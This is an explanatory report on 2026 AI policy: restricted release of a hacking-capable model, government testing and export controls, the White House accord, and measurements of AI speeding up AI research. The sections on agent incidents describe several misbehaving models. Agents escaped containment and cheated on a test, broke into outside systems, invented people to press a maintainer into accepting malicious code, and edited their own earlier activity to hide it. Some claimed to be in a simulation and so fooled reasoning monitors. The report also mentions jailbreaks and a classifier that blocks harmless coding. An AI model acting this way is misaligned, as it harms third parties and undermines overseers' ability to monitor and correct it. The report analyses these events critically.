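Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and its skill at hacking came from its skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic therefore couldn't easily sell the model's useful abilities without the dangerous ones. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme through which Anthropic instead gave chosen defenders access to the model. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

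The partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning code and attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. A review in which the model read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375. A thorough search might take many such reviews, but the obstacle for most organisations was getting permission to use the model rather than the price.

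Defenders used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it. They found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many flaws that were still open, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a code that revealed no details but would let it prove later what it had known.

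Anthropic chose these examples, and the number of flaws found is little evidence of how many have been fixed. Still, the case for holding the model back was good. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the independent developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare.

Anthropic widened access in two steps. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. The public had waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 6 October Anthropic, which had previously chosen the partner organisations itself, opened three tiers of access to its most capable models and let security professionals apply. It moved the existing partners into one of these tiers.

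### Why officials changed course

Mythos most likely moved the administration because it made the danger concrete. The flaws were in software that federal agencies, banks and power companies run. National security was also the only area where federal policy in 2025 already supported government testing of models. And a private company that the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk was deciding who could use the model to defend themselves.

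The government first responded through CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing body. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI tests models before and after release, often in versions with reduced safeguards or none, and sometimes in classified settings. When it announced the agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to stop a release.

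The White House abruptly postponed a planned executive order in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) attributes the postponement to Trump's worry about stifling innovation. The only substantive difference it found in the version he signed on 2 June was that the government would get models for up to 30 days instead of 90. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, calls this a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

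By Epoch AI's estimate, 90 days is about half of closed models' lead over open-weight models in hacking, and 30 days is about a sixth. Thirty days is long enough for METR to measure a model's time horizon but too short for a trial like the eight-week one with novices.

### What the June order allows

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models". A model is covered if its ability to carry out cyberattacks passes a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must consult White House advisers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). There is no minimum for training compute or revenue, so the order could cover small models, which Newsom had said SB 1047 would overlook. But the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen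 but was poor at hacking, and the threshold has no separate test for loss of control.

A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is building is covered. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the classified tests, and the NSA director decides.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model next.
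4. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not specify how long the partners will have it before the public does. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month.

The order gives officials no new power to delay or refuse the release of a model that does badly in the tests, or to require safeguards. They can share the results with the developer "as appropriate". They can also spread fixes through a clearinghouse, which the order creates to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without some basis in statute.

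A developer that disagrees with the government has little recourse. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond, and that developers have limited ability to challenge a decision based on classified tests. The order also preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used that kind of authority ten days after Trump signed the order.

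### Eighteen days of export controls

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

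Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

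If that account is right, the directive removed very little danger. But almost all the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, and officials may have worried that a minor weakness in the safeguards would lead to a more serious one. Export controls were still a poor way to address that worry, because they restrict users by nationality, and an American criminal can use a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) as well as a foreign criminal can. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from American companies that were using it to fix their own software.

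The government had also seen Fable before its release. Anthropic says US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards in the weeks before the launch. This seriously weakens review before release as a way to give companies certainty, because a company can submit to testing, launch its product, and lose it three days later.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

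The model returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often, so the dispute left users with a worse product as well as lost time. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the same Commerce Department that had restricted the model, tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

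Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to lend them staff and computing power. With Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A shared scale would be useful for deciding when to act. But the first measure would rate a jailbreak as less severe whenever rival models could already do the same thing, which encourages the gradual build-up of risk that the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

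### The request to OpenAI and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, discusses both episodes.

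Later in July CNBC reported that the government had begun deciding who got early access to new frontier models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of the story).

The voluntary framework that the June order called for was ready by its deadline of 1 August. It provides for assessments of how well models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House declined to release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on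 13 October, after the White House accord of September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies sharing models with foreign governments.

There is a decent case for classifying the tests, because attackers could use a published list of hacking tasks to decide what to practise, and developers could train their models to pass. That argument doesn't apply to the procedure, since a company could know how long a review lasts, who decides and how to contest the decision without learning any test questions. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and groups on both the left and the right have asked for the framework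 to be published.

### Whether approval already exists

Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The four best-documented cases only partly support this claim.

| Model | What the government did | Effect on access | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
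| Mythos Preview | Held discussions with Anthropic, which restricted the model by its own choice | No general release | Chosen defenders went first |
| Fable 5 | Imposed export controls three days after release | Offline for almost three weeks | New classifier, with more false alarms |
| Mythos 5 | Imposed the same controls, then approved selected US organisations | Offline for two weeks for those organisations, longer for others | American users returned first |
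| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch, then reportedly cleared a broad one | Broad launch delayed by at least 12 days | Government knew the first users |

Only the GPT-5.6 case closely resembles approval before release. The government acted on Fable after release, which makes that case a recall. The two are connected, however, because OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after watching Anthropic lose its best products, and so had good reason to doubt that it could refuse. The Center for American Progress concludes that no single step creates a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one.

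People with quite different politics agree on this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a right-leaning technology think tank, describes the result as involuntary preapproval and says that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows the requirements. Without a known standard, a developer has to finish the model before it can find out what officials want, so it can't build the required safeguards during training.

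Hashim and colleagues are therefore roughly right about the largest American developers, at least for the summer of 2026. But the practice lacks most of what makes a licence useful to the government or developers. No law requires a company to apply, and the government has published no standard for companies to meet. Chinese developers can also publish their models' weights without asking the US government.

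Unwritten rules are also easier to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. It concedes that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos too, but thinks this administration's history of punishing critics, including its legal fight with Anthropic, leaves little reason to trust it. The testers' independence is also in doubt. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISI (now CAISSI) had been reporting informally to a White House office.

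The direct delays so far have been short. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. A twelve-day delay is a small part of a six-month lead, and reviews can overlap. Anthropic published its assessments of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so a 30-day review of each would have meant testing both at once for part of the time. Uncertainty is probably a bigger problem than delay. A foreign hospital or bank that lost access to Fable overnight has a reason to prefer a model whose weights it can keep.

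### How much time restricted release buys

Restricted release gives defenders a head start, but that head start protects the public only if someone finds the flaw, the maintainers write a patch, and everyone who runs the software installs it in time. A patch can even help attackers at first, because comparing the old and new code can reveal the flaw.

Early access mainly benefits the organisations that a developer or an official thinks of first. It is sensible to start with large software companies, since one repair at Microsoft or in the Linux kernel protects millions of machines. But early access also gives those companies experience with a powerful general-purpose model that smaller competitors can't get, although limiting its use to defensive work reduces this advantage. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, including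 covered models where appropriate. These organisations have the fewest security staff, so access alone may not help them much. Defenders abroad waited longest, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners.

The head start is also temporary. By July, OpenAI had its own cyber model and a similar group of partners, called Daybreak. The protection can last as long as rivals also restrict access, but it ends once a comparable model is released with open weights. If Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models is right, the best open-weight model in October was about as capable as closed models had been in March or April, so something close to Mythos Preview became downloadable about half a year after Anthropic decided to withhold it.

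Half a year is enough time to fix many of the most widely used programs. It helps much less if a water utility runs equipment that the supplier no longer updates, because the utility would need to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the internet.

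## Incidents with AI agents and the White House accord, July to December 2026

The US government's improvised reviews in the summer of 2026 covered models just before or just after their public release. In the second half of July, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets, and no customer was involved. Until then, the evidence on loss of control had come mostly from forecasts and laboratory demonstrations.

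### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, with some safeguards switched off to show the model's full ability. The company intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face.

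According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Much of this was unnecessary even for cheating, because most of the agents already had the correct answers. They wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them.

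*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible for the intrusion, and that observers considered the incident the first real-world case of loss of control. The immediate consequences were limited, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

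OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents first ran code at Hugging Face, a security alert led staff to the same test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders in charge didn't realise that the agents had been communicating. The agents were back online the next day.

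Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing its source. The following day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI investigated its agents only after another alert on 19 July. On 20 July it matched credentials the agents had collected to ones stolen from Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. OpenAI was very slow to discover its role but disclosed it quickly once it knew.

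Afterwards, OpenAI locked down the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

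OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on this test. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, which its own researchers' models lacked, can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

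A review before release would not have covered the main model, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. OpenAI's own safety framework could have applied only if the company had rated the model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts thought the attack showed OpenAI's models had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyber risk. That rating would have triggered the promised halt in development, but the first model OpenAI rated Critical was Astra, six weeks after the company disclosed the attack.

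### Four incidents in Anthropic's records

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Forkast. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It disclosed that incident on 9 September. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

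An outside company, which Forkast identifies as Irregular, had built all the tests. According to the instructions Claude received, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

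Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after finding no way to abandon its task. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

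In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September, after further work, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

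This is a good argument for letting developers report an incident before they understand it and requiring them to correct the report later. Waiting for a settled explanation would have delayed the warning by weeks, and treating the first report as final would have left officials with the wrong explanation.

Anthropic runs these tests before releasing its models, so Mythos 5 had probably attacked outsiders before partners received it on 9 June. The company's checks had not detected misalignment that severe. Anthropic now tests for this behaviour directly, monitors its systems more thoroughly, and sets requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also gave METR broad access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

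In a simulated version of one misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were still willing roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation reflects real conditions. It also found that one new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it would have believed the model's claim to be in a simulation. This finding also matters for OpenAI, which relies heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning.

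### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

The UK incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI was running a cybersecurity challenge with several models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, both common practices in such tests, but had no dedicated system for monitoring the models as they worked. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs, 10 of which included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

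In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but warned that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had narrowly prevented it.

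An agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. In September, Anthropic said it was partly reassuring that Claude had neither coordinated with other agents nor tried to conceal evidence in the company's own four incidents. That assessment excluded the UK test, in which Claude did both.

A general security alert on the morning of 28 July drew attention to unusual data leaving AISI's systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour, and AISI published its account a week later. Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI now requires a reason for giving a test internet access. It is also introducing live monitoring,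 as well as checks that models can solve each task in the intended way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

AISI could not tell at first whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation and asked the model about its actions. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

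These results make it hard to dismiss the behaviour as an innocent mistake about whether the model was in a test, although a simulation can't fully establish what the model would do outside one. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss almost any bad test result by citing the model's excuse. AISI (2026) adds that such failures also matter outside testing, because people increasingly leave models to work unsupervised on long tasks. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises a separate assessment in which Anthropic also judged the model's overreach and dishonesty severe.

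### Rules that begin too late

The incidents had different causes, but in each case the organisation was slow to notice what its agents were doing.

| Incident | Activity began | Organisation noticed | Public learned of it | How agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Break-in from 10 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 21 July | Escaped containment |
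| Anthropic's earliest | January | August | 9 September | Configuration error |
| UK test | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | Deliberate access |

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticises people for lumping these cases together. But he says that in all of them, nobody was monitoring the tests properly. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says. The same rule applies to government testers as well as companies, so moving evaluations to a public body would not by itself have prevented the problem.

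The state reporting deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days start only once a developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Anthropic took seven months to notice the January incident, so the 12-day difference between the deadlines hardly matters in that case. Requiring developers to monitor agents during training and testing would probably produce more early warnings than shortening the reporting deadline.

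Most disclosure duties are also tied to a model's release, which is too late for these cases. A company can publish a transparency report at launch without knowing that its model attacked someone during testing. AISI now warns that harm can come from capable agents in internal research or with privileged access, as well as from people misusing public models. The EU's duties may not cover such research, and California's incident rules omit break-ins that injure nobody. The clearest cases of loss of control so far therefore fall partly or wholly outside both.

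The UK test also shows the risk of relying on organisations to learn from one another. Anthropic had already stopped its own cyber evaluations when AISI began the runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. A direct warning might have led AISI to restrict internet access, although AISI had gone ahead with the test after OpenAI's public disclosure. A reporting system is much more useful if somebody is responsible for passing warnings to other testers and making sure they act on them.

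### Hurried testing and the lawsuit against OpenAI

On 29 September The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. Executives had called for faster model testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks, according to Duball's summary of the report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

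OpenAI's August account differs in emphasis. The company wrote that it had tested and validated the isolated environment, and that its agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. It also admitted that the incident should never have happened and that earlier signals should have triggered a response. Both accounts could be true. Better checks might have missed the unknown flaws, but they could have led OpenAI to extend its existing monitors to the test. The emails suggest that pressure for speed affected safety before anything had gone wrong, when waiting had an obvious downside and no obvious benefit.

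OpenAI also faces a class action in San Francisco over the attack. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow allege that OpenAI violated California's law against unauthorised computer access. They argue that the company is responsible even though its agents acted autonomously. That will be hard for a court to decide, since nobody at OpenAI appears to have ordered the break-in. If the claim succeeds, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their agents, even where AI laws don't require it.

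Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI. He asked instead for $100 million worth of computing and complete records of the agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Any victim would depend on the developer for such records, because the developer has most of the evidence of what its agents did and why. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

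### The White House accord

On the day the Times published its report, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

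1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls and monitoring work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
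4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This applies ordinary corporate risk management to AI and addresses real weaknesses. In SaferAI's grading of twelve safety frameworks, seven companies had scored zero for internal audit. The first commitment also starts during training, so unlike most release rules, it covers the stage where the summer's incidents happened.

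If OpenAI had met the commitments in May, an internal team with the right authority could have noticed that the company's monitors weren't running on its most dangerous cyber test. When staff saw agents reaching the internet later that month, the team could have followed up until someone fixed the cause. The outside auditor could then have checked the repair, and the board would have heard if management resumed testing too soon. These steps require people who can interrupt a project that executives want finished, but they don't require new science.

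The accord lets the companies decide what counts as an adequate control. The four commitments do not set a level of danger at which a company must halt training or withhold a model, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The third commitment depends on outsiders examining the models, but when asked about oversight, Trump replied that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models.

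Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, despite their parts in CAISI's testing and the dispute over Fable. No Chinese or European developer signed either. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which other companies could later adopt. They also acknowledged in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start".

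### The Super Intelligence Force

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force was given the job of making the accord more definite. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael as vice chairs. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

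The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The last subject adds to federal policy, since the June order on testing had covered only models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Michael, who is also a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Such an incident would probably do far too little harm to require a report under state law. A system that collects cases like this could be better than the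 state laws at revealing patterns before anyone is hurt.

The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so it is unclear what the government would do to a company that reported late. Officials can apply pressure in other ways, as they did to Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted Fable. A company might therefore report promptly to avoid angering the administration, or say as little as possible for fear of another sudden restriction. Clear rules about how officials may use a report would make it less risky for companies to be candid.

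On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's commitments, which had originally had none. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
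| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These companies agreed to hire auditors within four weeks, which is impressively fast given that Illinois won't require an outside audit until 2028. However, the auditors have no deadline to finish, and they may start work a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check. The standards will also be internal, so a company could pass by setting easy ones. The task force's 120-day period ends only 12 days after the January deadlines, so the task force will have little time to judge whether the new controls work.

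### Whether safety and innovation conflict

After signing the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." He argued that companies would create technology to make AI safer as well as more capable. The summer's incidents partly support his view. Monitors that OpenAI already had could have caught its agents, and the attack forced the company to stop important training runs, move staff to security work and delay research at significant cost. In hindsight, a few more checks in May would almost certainly have taken less time than the disruption that followed.

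But a company must choose its precautions before it knows whether it will need them. OpenAI's monitoring adds about a fifth to its computing costs, and staff who check a test environment can't spend that time improving a model. A rival that skips those checks gains time if nothing goes wrong. Huang's claim is more convincing about a company's long-run interests than about the choice an executive makes with a launch date to meet.

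Critics want developers to pay for the harm they cause. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing AI's harms requires strong legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between companies, because the public bears the consequences of their unsafe decisions. One advantage of liability is that officials don't need to know in advance which control a company should use. A developer that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it, whether that is monitoring, isolation or a less dangerous test.

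Liability works less well for catastrophic risk. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and victims may struggle to prove what an agent did without the developer's records. A pandemic could also cause far more damage than any company could pay for, so the damages a company might owe would not reflect the full danger. Binding rules could require monitoring and outside checks before anyone is hurt, and could cover companies that refused to sign the accord. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Such change is a fair reason not to write a particular security technique into law, but a duty to monitor dangerous tests would not go out of date so quickly.

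## Proposals to license models or limit the pace of development, 2026

Most laws on frontier developers concern what the companies must test, publish or report, and none limits how fast they may make their models more capable. In the second half of 2026, employees, executives and members of Congress began to propose such limits, which supporters call pacing, because AI had started to speed up AI research. If that continues, each model will help build a better one sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and developers will have less time to test and protect each model.

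### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence of this acceleration comes from METR. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

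METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The figure depends on the method used. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

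Unreleased models make it hard to argue that AI progress jumped only once, at Mythos, with no lasting change in its rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument. An official who saw only released models would therefore have noticed the acceleration late.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

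Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times the labour.

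Cotra's range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for the easiest discoveries having already gone. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. This is a very simple model, and people are not always good judges of their own productivity, so both numbers deserve less weight than METR's measurement. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of progress in methods and details of what might slow Anthropic down. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the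 next year. This is one of the most important findings in the assessment and one of the hardest to verify.

Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from the government. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without making it public.

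The assessment had other limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR employee had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

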